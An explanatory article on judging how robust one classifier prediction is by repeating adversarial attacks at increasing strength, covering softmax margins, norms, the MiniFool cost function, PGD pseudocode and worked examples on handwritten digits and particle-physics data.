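# Measuring the robustness of a single classification by scanning adversarial attack strength

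## What does it mean for one prediction to be robust?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "signal" or "background" for a detector reading. An adversarial attack alters an input, usually by very little, to lower the classifier's score for the class it first predicted. Most researchers use attacks to evaluate whole models, by counting how many test inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. They can also test a single prediction by attacking one input repeatedly at increasing strength and plotting the score as a curve, which may fall at low strength or only at high strength. In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) considered a prediction robust if its score fell only at high strength, and found that the scores of wrong predictions tended to fall at lower strengths than those of correct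 ones. MiniFool is an attack algorithm that they first wrote for a search for tau neutrinos.

### A handwritten 9

One test case is a greyscale image of a handwritten 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers, each giving one pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. The classifier turns these into ten raw outputs called logits, one for each digit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and the digit with the largest logit is the predicted class.

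The softmax function converts logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten results. Suppose the logits for the image are 5 for "9", 2 for "4", 1 for "7" and −2 for each of the other seven digits. The powers are then about 148.4 for "9", 7.4 for "4", 2.7 for "7" and 0.14 for each of the others, which add up to roughly 159.5. So "9" gets a score of 148.4 / 159.5, or 0.93, while "4" gets 0.05 and "7" gets 0.02. The score of the predicted class is also called the confidence.

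Adding the same constant to all ten logits doesn't change the scores, so only the differences between logits matter. The most useful difference is the logit margin, which is the logit of the class first predicted minus the largest logit of any other class. In the example it is 5 − 2 = 3, so the score for "9" is e³, or about 20, times the score for "4". At a margin of zero two classes tie, and below zero the prediction has flipped. When Flek and colleagues attacked their 9, the network classified the altered image as a "4" with a score of 93%, and the score for "9" was 6%. Those two scores give a margin of about −2.7.

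### How far away is the nearest flip?

An adversarial perturbation is the set of changes that an attack adds to an input, one for each input value. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three commonly used norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed.

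The L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel, and the L2 norm, which measures Euclidean length, can disagree badly about which of two changes is larger. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel fully white gives a size of 1 in both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore ten times as large as the other in L∞, but only a little more than a third as large in L2. A robustness figure means little without the norm used to measure it. Carlini and Wagner did not choose a best norm, and noted that none perfectly matches what people see as similar.

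The robustness of one prediction is the size, in a chosen norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes it. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call this the input space margin, the distance from the input to the model's decision boundary, where the leading classes tie. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it using a ball around the input. The prediction is robust at the ball's radius if the ball does not reach the boundary.

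For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance has an exact formula. Each pixel has a weight, and the logit margin is the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The L2 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the Euclidean length of the list of weights. The L∞ distance is the margin divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the margin is 3, which for two classes means a score of 95%, and each of the 784 weights is +0.5 or −0.5, the L2 distance is 3 / 14, about 0.21, and the L∞ distance is 3 / 392, or less than 0.008 (ignoring that a black pixel cannot get any darker). Shifting every pixel by less than one per cent of the brightness range, each in the damaging direction, is enough to bring the score down to 50%, because the small effects add up over 784 pixels. Deep networks have no such formula, and computing their exact distance is intractable, so people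 use attacks instead.

This definition does not refer to the true class, as Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) state explicitly in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, instead use a "radius of robustness" within which the model must give the correct label, so any misclassified input has a radius of zero. That is sensible for grading a model, but it can't show whether wrong predictions are more fragile than right ones, because it makes them so by definition. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) lists several notions of robustness, including "prediction-change" robustness, which is what a scan over attack strength measures.

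Even a perfect classifier would be more robust on some inputs than on others. Giraudon and colleagues point out that a classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and that some inputs must lie close to a border. A 9 whose loop does not quite close is near the 4s, and a small change can turn it into an actual 4. Low robustness may therefore reflect an ambiguous image rather than a defect in the model.

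### Correct, confident, robust

A prediction is correct if the predicted class is the true one, which nobody can tell from the model alone. Confidence can be read directly from the model's output. Robustness is a distance in input space, and measuring it requires an attack. The three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 90 of every 100 predictions made with a score of 0.9 are right. Calibration describes many predictions taken together and does not directly measure how far any one input lies from the decision boundary.

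How robust a confident prediction is depends on how steeply the logit margin falls as the input changes. If it falls steeply, a small change can reduce even a large margin to zero. Ngnawé and colleagues compared logit margin with estimated distance to the decision boundary in image classifiers, most of which had been adversarially trained, meaning that their training data included attacked images. For most of these models, the two measures ranked inputs similarly, with a correlation of up to 0.86, but for two models the correlation was markedly weaker. Logit margin may therefore be a fair proxy for robustness in one network and a poor one in another, and the result does not cover networks without adversarial training.

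Flek and colleagues give an example of a confident prediction that was easy to overturn. Their network read a second handwritten 9 as an "8" with a score of almost 99% and gave the true class less than 1%. They then ran an attack designed only to lower the score of "8", assuming a 20% uncertainty in each pixel's brightness. The score of "8" dropped to 16% and "9" rose to 83%. The 9 that the network had read correctly also flipped, to a "4", at the same setting, so these two images don't show that the "8" prediction was overturned because it was wrong.

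In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked the test images of three standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and sorted each collection into ten equal groups by the size of the change needed to flip the prediction. Accuracy and confidence both rose with robustness, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest among the images that were easiest to flip, although the most fragile ImageNet group was relatively well calibrated. These results give some reason to hope that robustness carries information about correctness, but they describe groups of images, and each group contained both right and wrong predictions.

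A wrong prediction can also be robust. Fawzi and colleagues give the simplest case, a classifier that gives the same answer to everything. If it labels every image a "9", no perturbation can change its prediction, but it is wrong about every 4. They also give the reverse case, in which a classifier is always correct but not robust. In their task, each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and every pixel is very slightly brighter in the vertical-line images and very slightly darker in the others. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels makes no errors, but a faint change in overall brightness flips its prediction because it doesn't detect the line's direction.

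Real networks can also make robust errors. Some classifiers certify a radius within which no change to the input can alter the label. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered an ImageNet photograph so that such a classifier mislabelled it with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The certificate was valid because it guaranteed only that the label was stable, not that it was correct. They made the image to produce this result, so it is little evidence of how common robust errors are in ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, their altered images had larger radii on average than natural ones at all four noise settings tested, but on ImageNet this was true at only one of three.

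A different kind of robust error occurs with handwritten digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes MNIST images altered within the bound that a model's training or certificate was meant to cover. The model kept its original label when it should have changed it, because a group of people labeled the altered images as a different digit.

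### Three families of attack

Every attack has to balance lowering the score for the original class (the class the model predicts for the unaltered input, right or wrong) against keeping the perturbation small. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than a hundred attack implementations, sorts attacks by which of these two aims they treat as a constraint.

A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the perturbation, usually with a bound written ε (epsilon), and searches within that limit for the perturbation that harms the classification most. With the L∞ norm and ε = 0.1, each pixel of the 9 may change by at most 0.1. The attack returns an altered image and its scores, whether or not the predicted class has changed. One run therefore shows how low the score went at one budget. To find the smallest budget that works, Cinà and colleagues repeat the attack, doubling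 ε after a failure and halving it after a success until they have one budget that fails and a larger one that succeeds. They then narrow the range between the two by bisection.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It returns an altered image at or just over the decision boundary, along with its distance from the original. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this distance is an upper bound on the true robustness, because a better search might have found a smaller perturbation. Since the top two classes are nearly tied at the altered image, its score gives almost no information about how the model's confidence changed between the original image and the boundary.

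Penalised attacks minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for whatever score the original class has left, without limiting the size or requiring a flip. Whether the classification flips depends on the relative weight of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner found this on MNIST with a closely related cost function, in which the penalty pushed the image towards a chosen wrong class. They varied the weight of the penalty, c, from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and always succeeded when it was above 1, but with larger changes than necessary. They chose to search for the smallest c that worked, which in effect makes theirs a minimum-norm attack. MiniFool keeps the trade-off between the two terms. Its cost function measures each change relative to the assumed uncertainty of that input value, and the original class keeps a high score if a flip would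 require changes that are too large on that scale.

### From one attack to a scan

A scan repeats an attack on the same input at increasing strengths. For a fixed-budget attack, the strength is ε. In MiniFool, it is the attack parameter s, which multiplies the assumed uncertainty of every input value, so a larger s reduces the penalty for a given change. At each strength, the analyst records the softmax score of the original class, even after another class has overtaken it. For the misread 9, this is always the score of "8". Plotting these scores against attack strength gives the input's score curve. The smallest strength at which the predicted class changes is the input's flip threshold.

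Each score along the curve measures how much of the model's support for the originally predicted class remains under attack. It is not the probability that the prediction is correct. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that attacks can seriously damage calibration, so a score that has fallen from 0.99 to 0.60 does not mean that the original prediction has a 60% chance of being correct.

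Computing a score curve requires only the model, the input and an attack, not the true class. Flek and colleagues therefore propose scans for unlabeled experimental data, such as the events IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole, has recorded. The robustness-perturbation curve, which Scionis and colleagues use to grade models, does require the true classes, because it tracks the share of a dataset that a model still classifies correctly as the allowed change grows.

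## How is a scan over attack strength carried out?

The procedure for a scan is much the same for every attack. The attacks described here need the model's gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input value changes. The model stays fixed throughout the scan.

1. Run the model on the unaltered input. Store the class with the largest logit as the original class, and its score as the value of the curve at zero strength.
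2. Choose a grid of strengths. Equal ratios usually work better than equal gaps, because nobody knows beforehand whether a prediction will flip at 0.01 or at 10. Ten strengths for every factor of ten, from 0.01 to 10, make 31 strengths, each about 26% larger than the last.
3. At each strength, attack the original input afresh. If the attack started from the image it made at the previous strength and measured its changes from there, the changes would pile up and the curve would understate them.
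4. Let the attack run until further steps make no difference.
5. Record the score of the original class, the class that now has the highest score, and the size of the change.
6. If the prediction has not flipped at the highest strength, extend the grid upwards. If it has, try strengths between the last failure and the first success to pin down the flip threshold.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing models under attack, suggests checking step 4 by doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether the attack improves. On photographs, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, gradient-based attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. The checklist also includes a test for the finished curve. The score of the original class should never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows. If the score does rise, the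 search has missed a stronger perturbation.

The record should include the top class because the original class's score doesn't always show whether the prediction has flipped. With two classes, a score below 0.5 means that it has, but with ten classes the original class can still be ahead. For example, if an attack on a 9 leaves scores of 0.40 for "9", 0.35 for "4" and 0.25 for the other eight digits together, the prediction is still "9". The prediction must have flipped if the score of "9" drops below 0.1, because the other nine digits then share more than 0.9 and at least one of them must be ahead. It can't have flipped if the score stays above 0.5. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the analyst has to look at the other scores. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this uncertain range starts at 0.001.

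Lowering the original class's score is also a slightly different goal from flipping the prediction. An attack may find one image that scores 0.35 for "9" and lower for every other digit, and another that scores 0.45 for "9" and 0.50 for "4". The first image gives the lower point on the score curve, but only the second flips the prediction. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying both attacks that lower the original class and attacks that raise a chosen other class, since either can succeed where the other fails. For a digit, targeting each of the other classes takes nine attacks at each strength instead of one.

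### MiniFool's cost function

For each input and each strength, MiniFool searches for the altered input with the lowest total cost. Flek and colleagues build that cost from two terms. The first measures the change to the input:

η = (1/N) × Σ ((x⁰ᵢ − xᵃᵢ) / σᵢ)²

N is the number of input values (784 for a digit), x⁰ᵢ is the original value of pixel i, xᵃᵢ is its altered value, and σᵢ is its assumed uncertainty. η is the mean squared change, measured in units of uncertainty. It is 1 if every pixel changes by exactly one uncertainty, and 0.25 if every pixel changes by half of one. The term restrains only this average and doesn't limit any single pixel, so η is also 1 if one pixel changes by 28 uncertainties and the other 783 stay the same, because 28² is 784.

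The second term measures how much of the original prediction is left:

β × (f − g)²

Here f is the softmax score of the original class for the altered input, and g is the target score for that class. Flek and colleagues normally set g to 0 and the weight β to 1, which reduces the term to f². This starts close to 1 for a confident prediction and approaches 0 as the attack succeeds. The term doesn't include the other classes, so the score that "9" loses can go to any other digit. To get a particular outcome, an analyst can instead set target scores for several classes. A different β may suit a network whose outputs don't range from 0 to 1.

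An optimiser minimises the sum λ = η + β(f − g)² separately for each input. If the original score is 0.93, the unaltered image has λ = 0.93² ≈ 0.86, all from the second term. An alteration is worthwhile only if it brings λ below 0.86. If a flip adds more to the first term than the fall in f² takes off the second, the minimum lies at or near the original image and the prediction doesn't change.

The attack parameter s scales each uncertainty, so that σᵢ = s × σᵢ⁰, where the nominal uncertainty σᵢ⁰ is the measurement error assumed at s = 1. Since σᵢ² is in the denominator of η, doubling s reduces η for any given change to a quarter of its value.

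Suppose that reducing the score from 0.93 to 0.10 takes a root-mean-square change of 0.3 nominal uncertainties. At s = 0.2, the penalty for this change is 0.3² / 0.2² = 2.25, and the remaining score adds 0.01. The total of 2.26 is far more than the 0.86 for making no change. At s = 0.4, the penalty falls to 0.56 and the total to 0.57, so flipping the classification gives the lower total. The two totals are equal at about s = 0.32. The real optimiser searches over all possible changes, including small ones that reduce the score slightly, so the curve need not jump at that point.

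The cost at the minimum can't exceed that of the unaltered input, which is at most 1, so η can't exceed 1 either. The root-mean-square change is therefore at most s nominal uncertainties, however many iterations the optimiser runs. Because a larger s lowers the cost added by a given change, the score at the true minimum never rises as s increases.

The analyst has to supply the nominal uncertainties, and Flek and colleagues did so differently in each application. For digits, they set σᵢ⁰ equal to the pixel's brightness, so s = 0.2 means a 20% uncertainty. For IceCube, they used 10% of the signal recorded in each pixel, so s = 2 means 20%. For particle jets, described by more than 600 quantities of different kinds, they had no good error estimates and gave every quantity a nominal uncertainty of 1 after rescaling. Values of s are therefore not comparable across applications, and whether s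 = 1 corresponds to a realistic measurement error depends on the nominal uncertainties chosen.

If a pixel's uncertainty is proportional to its brightness, a black pixel has zero uncertainty, and computing η would require dividing by zero. In the IceCube application, Flek and colleagues attacked only pixels with a recorded signal, so the attack could strengthen or weaken existing signals but not create new ones. They did not keep the altered digits within the original brightness range, so some pixels could become brighter than white.

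The formula for η treats the errors of different pixels as independent. If they are correlated, Flek and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with (x⁰ − xᵃ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x⁰ − xᵃ), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the errors vary together. If two sensors tend to err in the same direction, raising both readings then gives a smaller η than raising one and lowering the other.

### Where the cost function comes from

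MiniFool descends from an attack that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the aim was to find the smallest L2 change that would make a model assign an image to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Searching directly under the condition "the class must now be 4" is hard, because the condition is either met or not and gives the search little guidance on the way. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a sum:

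c × (squared L2 distance) + loss

The loss was typically the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the score for the chosen class. The minimisation was repeated with different values of c to find the one that gave the closest misclassified image.

Carlini and Wagner put the constant c on the misclassification term instead, so that a larger c favours misclassification over closeness, and compared seven versions of that term. The quality of the resulting images differed by a factor of three between the best version and the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual choice until then. Their preferred version subtracts the logit of the chosen class from the largest logit among the other classes and sets any negative result to zero.

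They attribute the difference to softmax scores, which hardly respond to small changes when a model is confident. For one of the score-based versions, the average gradient was about one millionth around the original image and one half at the nearest misclassified image. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore much too large near the decision boundary, where it makes the search favour misclassification over a small distance.

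Flek and colleagues keep the sum of two terms but change the terms. They divide each change by the pixel's uncertainty, so the same change adds less to the sum for a pixel with a large measurement error than for a precisely measured one. They no longer choose a wrong class to target, and they replace the loss with the squared score of the original class. They also apply the attack strength to the uncertainties instead of using a separate constant.

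Despite this last difference, s² plays the same role as Carlini and Wagner's c. Multiplying the whole cost by s² doesn't move its minimum, and the result is the mean squared change, measured in nominal uncertainties, plus s² × f² (with β = 1). Carlini and Wagner's experiment with c from 0.01 to 100 therefore has the same form as a scan of s from 0.1 to 10, although the values don't correspond because the distance and the penalty are in different units. They used the sweep only to learn how to choose c, whereas the whole sweep is the result of a MiniFool scan.

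The squared softmax score brings back the problem that Carlini and Wagner had identified. With two classes, the slope of f² with respect to the logit margin is 2f²(1 − f), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.0002 at 0.9999, so an optimiser may barely move away from a very confident prediction. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), a group that includes most of the MiniFool team, tried a hybrid attack in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*. It still measures changes in units of uncertainty but bases its penalty on the logit. One reason they give is that the output score saturates.

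### A simpler scan with a fixed-budget attack

A scan can do without uncertainties altogether. The quickest version uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as a cheap way to generate adversarial images. It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

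xᵃ = x⁰ + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x⁰)

The directions don't depend on ε, so the whole scan needs only one gradient, plus one run of the model for each strength. For a linear classifier with two classes, this attack makes the most damaging change that the L∞ limit allows. The earlier linear classifier, with a margin of 3 and 784 weights of +0.5 or −0.5, would have a margin of exactly 3 − 392ε under attack (again ignoring the limits on brightness).

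In a deep network, the gradient at the original image may not show how the loss changes further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points within the limit. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and different starting points ended at similar losses. Even with 100,000 starting points for each of five images per dataset, they found no extreme outliers. A few random starts are therefore a sensible precaution in a scan, but thousands are probably unnecessary on networks like theirs.

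A PGD scan of one image looks like this in pseudocode:

```
k = class with the largest logit for x0
record strength 0 and the score of k for x0

for each eps in the grid:
    best = x0
    repeat 5 times:
        x = x0 + random numbers between -eps and eps
        x = clip(x, 0, 1)
        repeat 40 times:
            G = gradient of -log(score of k) at x
            x = x + (eps / 10) * sign(G)
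            x = clip(x, x0 - eps, x0 + eps)
            x = clip(x, 0, 1)
            if score of k is lower for x than for best:
                best = x
    record eps, score of k for best,
           top class for best, size of (best - x0)
```

The numbers of starts and steps are only examples. The code keeps the best image from any step because the last step is not always the most successful. To find the flip threshold as well, the analyst should note whether the top class changed at any step.

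In a scan, the label k has to be the original class, meaning the one the network predicted before the attack. Papers on adversarial attacks usually define the loss with the true class, because the attacks are meant to make a correct model fail. For the 9 that the network misread as an "8", an attack on the true label would lower the score of "9" and might even raise the score of "8".

The step size must also grow with ε. A tutorial for Captum, an open-source library for examining PyTorch models, runs PGD with a limit of 0.13 and seven steps of 0.02, which can move a pixel by at most 0.14. If a scan over ε used these steps and started from the original image, every strength above 0.14 would give the same result, and the curve would go flat for a reason unrelated to the model.

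### What the horizontal axis measures

In a PGD or FGSM scan, ε is the same limit for every pixel, whether it is black, white or noisy, and changes within that limit are not penalized. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε unless the pixel reaches the end of the brightness range. In a MiniFool scan, s sets how heavily changes are penalized, so two images attacked at the same s may change by very different amounts. The recorded size of the change is therefore more important for MiniFool than for PGD.

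The flip thresholds also differ in meaning. A threshold in ε is an upper bound on the L∞ distance to the boundary, while a threshold in s is the strength at which the gain from the flip outweighs the penalty for the change, so it also depends on the original score. In the example above, a change of 0.3 nominal uncertainties lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.10, and the gain outweighed the penalty at s = 0.32. If the score had started at 0.60, the gain would have been smaller and would not have outweighed the penalty until s = 0.51. A threshold in s can therefore overstate how far an unconfident prediction is from the boundary.

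A scan can combine a hard limit with physical units. Flek and colleagues (2026) use a form of PGD in which no input value may change by more than N_σ times its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 10% and N_σ is 2, a reading of 50 must stay between 40 and 60. Sweeping N_σ would give a fixed-budget scan with an axis similar to MiniFool's, except that the limit applies to each value and not to the average. Their attack also penalises changes that would visibly distort the distribution of an input quantity over many events. They added this penalty because MiniFool can shift a quantity in the same direction throughout a sample, which random measurement errors would not do. The penalty needs a whole sample of events, so a scan of a single input would have to leave it out.

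"Attack strength" has a second meaning in the literature. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, use it for the number of iterations or model queries an attack makes. They plot accuracy against this number and, separately, against the perturbation budget. The first curve shows how many iterations or queries the attack needed at a fixed budget, but it doesn't measure how far the input had to move.

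### Settings, computing time and software

MiniFool uses Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step for each input value according to its recent gradients. The learning rate, which roughly sets the length of a step, is 0.00001 by default. For scans, Flek and colleagues raise it to 0.1 × s to speed up convergence. If each step moves a pixel by about one learning rate, changing its brightness by 0.2 takes about 20,000 steps at the default rate and ten at the scan rate for s = 0.2. Flek and colleagues checked that smaller learning rates gave identical results, and they advise tuning these settings for each application.

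MiniFool takes up to a few seconds to produce one adversarial example on an ordinary workstation, longer than most other attacks. At two seconds each, a scan of 31 strengths takes about a minute per input. Scanning 400 digits one after another would take almost seven hours, and scanning a million jets would take about two years. When Flek and colleagues attacked their full test set of a million jets, they limited MiniFool to ten iterations. For the score curves, they selected 200 jets and allowed up to 1,000 iterations at each strength so that the attack could converge fully.

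The PGD scan in the pseudocode needs 200 gradients at each strength, or 6,200 for 31 strengths. Carlini and Wagner's search takes far more computation. In their comparison of penalty terms, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 Adam iterations for each value, or 200,000 iterations to find one distance. However, they note that Adam usually came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations.

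Someone who wants only the flip threshold of a fixed-budget attack can bisect a grid of 31 strengths, which takes about five attacks instead of 31. Bisection skips most of the strengths, so it doesn't give the full score curve.

The MiniFool code is open source, with versions for TensorFlow and PyTorch and a small MNIST example. Captum provides FGSM and PGD, and a tool that records the logit and softmax score of a given class under several attacks. In its tutorial, the softmax score for a picture of a truck drops from 0.9997 to 0.04 under FGSM with ε = 0.15. Another Captum tool varies any one parameter of an attack until the prediction changes, either by stepping through the values or by binary search. The parameter can be something other than a distance, such as the width of a blur in the tutorial, where the prediction changes from truck to car at a width of 7 pixels.

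The Python package safeai has a function that sweeps a list of strengths, but it returns one robustness score per strength for a whole dataset, so it can't replace a loop that stores each input's scores. It also requires class labels for adversarial attacks and expects the true ones. For HopSkipJump, one of the attacks it offers, the "strengths" are numbers of iterations.

Two programs that implement the same attack can give very different curves. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They scored each version by how closely it matched the best results of all the attacks they tested, with 100% meaning no measurable gap. On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's version scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice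 of loss function. Some of the implementations they tested also can't use a different ε for each input in a batch. This rules out bisecting many flip thresholds in one batch, but it doesn't affect a scan over a common grid.

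## Why does the score fall gradually for some inputs and abruptly for others?

The shape of a score curve depends on the original logit margin, how steeply that margin falls as the input changes, and the kind of attack. The calculations below illustrate these effects with invented numbers. They use a model with two classes and a margin that changes linearly near the input, because each effect can then be calculated exactly.

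### A linear model under a fixed budget

With two classes, the softmax score of the original class depends only on the logit margin z:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A margin of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of 4 gives 0.98. Beyond that the score can rise only slightly, and doubling the margin to 8 raises it to just 0.9997.

Let m be the margin for the unaltered input, let wᵢ be the rate at which the margin changes with input value i, and let W be the sum of the absolute values |wᵢ|. As with the earlier linear classifier, an attack with an L∞ limit of ε can take at most εW off the margin, so the score curve is

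score = sigmoid(m − εW)

and the prediction flips at ε = m/W (ignoring the limits on brightness). W is therefore the exchange rate between the logit margin and the distance to the decision boundary.

Two inputs can start with the same score but differ in robustness. Suppose both have m = 4, so both start with a score of 0.982. If W is 100 for the first and 400 for the second, the first flips at ε = 0.04 and the second at ε = 0.01, a quarter of the attack strength. At ε = 0.02, the first still has a score of 0.88, while the second is down to 0.02.

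W also determines how sudden the fall looks on a linear axis. The first input's score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over a change of 0.044 in ε, and the second's over a change of only 0.011. On a logarithmic axis, which suits a grid with equal ratios, the two curves have exactly the same shape, but the second lies further to the left. Their shape on this axis depends only on the original margin m. With m = 4, ε has to grow by a factor of 3.4 to bring the score from 0.9 to 0.1, but with m = 8 a factor of 1.8 is enough. A steep fall on a logarithmic axis may therefore mean only that the model started out very confident.

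With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin and its own W. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that for a linear classifier, the nearest boundary belongs to the rival with the smallest ratio of margin to W, which need not be the rival with the second-highest score. The handwritten 9 with logits of 5 for "9", 2 for "4" and 1 for "7" has a margin of 3 over "4" and 4 over "7". If W were 100 for "4" and 400 for "7", an attack would need ε = 0.03 to reach "4" but only 0.01 to reach "7".

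### How linear are real networks?

A deep network's logits often change almost linearly along the path of an attack, even though the network itself is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and recorded all ten logits of one network as ε varied. The logits followed nearly straight segments with occasional bends. Carlini and Wagner ran a wider test on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial version and found that the logit of the chosen wrong class rose mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. They concluded that the score of that class follows a sigmoid.

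Neither experiment was a scan. A PGD scan can find a different direction at every ε, and a correlation of 0.9 does not rule out bends. *DeepFool* handles curvature by applying the linear formula repeatedly until the class changes. Each step approximates the network by a linear model at the current image and moves the image to that model's boundary.

You can't tell from the original margin whether the linear approximation will hold. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, proved that a classifier can have an input with an arbitrarily large margin even though the logits nearby change arbitrarily steeply. They proved this by constructing such a classifier, so the result doesn't indicate how common these inputs are in trained networks.

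A limit on how steeply the margin can fall guarantees a lower bound on the distance to a flip, even for a curved network. If the margin starts at m and can fall by at most L per unit of L2 distance, the prediction can't flip within a distance of m/L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews bounds of this kind.

### The same model under a penalised attack

MiniFool minimises the sum of η, the penalty for changing the input, and the squared score of the original class. The first step in finding the score curve is to work out the lowest penalty for reducing the margin by an amount t.

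The cheapest way is to change each input value in proportion to (σᵢ⁰)² × wᵢ, which puts the largest changes where the nominal uncertainty is large and the margin is sensitive. Substituting these changes into the formula for η gives

η = (t/K)², where K = s × G × √N and G² = Σ (σᵢ⁰ × wᵢ)²

Here N is the number of input values, and G measures how strongly the margin responds to input changes as large as the nominal uncertainties. K is proportional to the attack parameter s, so for any one input, a scan over K is a scan over s with the axis rescaled. For example, if each of 784 pixels has a nominal uncertainty of 0.1 and a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, G is 0.28 and K is 7.84 × s.

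The attack now has only one number to choose, the reduction t that minimises

(t/K)² + sigmoid(m − t)²

The slope of this sum is zero at a minimum, so t = K² × f² × (1 − f), where f is the remaining score. The equation can have more than one solution, and the score curve follows whichever gives the smallest sum. The table gives the resulting scores for three original margins.

| K | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
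|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.9997 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.9997 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.9997 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Sudden drop | none | 0.96 to 0.70 at K ≈ 4.6 | 0.9997 to 0.41 at K ≈ 9.2 |
| Flip | K ≈ 2.8 | K ≈ 5.7 | K ≈ 9.2 |

With m = 1, the score falls smoothly and passes 0.5 near K = 2.8. With m = 4, it hardly changes at first, drops suddenly from about 0.96 to 0.70 near K = 4.6, and then falls gradually until the classification flips near K = 5.7. With m = 8, it stays at 0.9997 until K is about 9.2, then drops suddenly to 0.41, which flips the classification.

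All three curves also have long tails because, once the score is low, its square is so small that reducing it further gains the attack little. At twice the flip threshold, the curve for m = 4 is at 0.23, while the fixed-budget curve for the same margin is at 0.02. A MiniFool curve that levels off well above zero is therefore not evidence that the original class still has much support.

### Why the score jumps

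The score drops abruptly because the function the attack minimizes can have two minima, one close to the original image and one far from it. With m = 8 and K = 9, the near minimum has a value of 0.999, nearly all of it from the remaining score. The far minimum, which lies past the decision boundary, is higher, at 1.03, because the larger change adds more to the penalty than it takes off the score. The attack therefore leaves the image almost unchanged. At K = 9.4, the penalty for a similar change is smaller, and the far minimum has a value of 0.96. The best solution is now past the boundary, although the network is the same and K has grown by less than 5%.

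Images between the two minima cost more than either. At K = 9, reducing the margin from 8 to 2 costs 1.22, since the attack has already paid for a substantial change while the score is still 0.88. The sigmoid is responsible for this hump. It is nearly flat at high margins, so the first part of the change buys almost no reduction in score. (An optimiser that starts from the original image may also stay in the nearby minimum after the other has become cheaper.)

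In the two-class model with β = 1, the curve jumps if the original margin is above about 3.5 (a score of 0.97). For margins between that and about 6 (a score of 0.997), the original class is still ahead just after the jump and loses its lead later. For larger margins, the jump itself flips the prediction. Many confident predictions are in these ranges, including the 9 that the network of Flek and colleagues misclassified as an "8" with a score of almost 99%. They describe the effect of s on their jet classifier as highly non-linear and say they expected this from the cost function.

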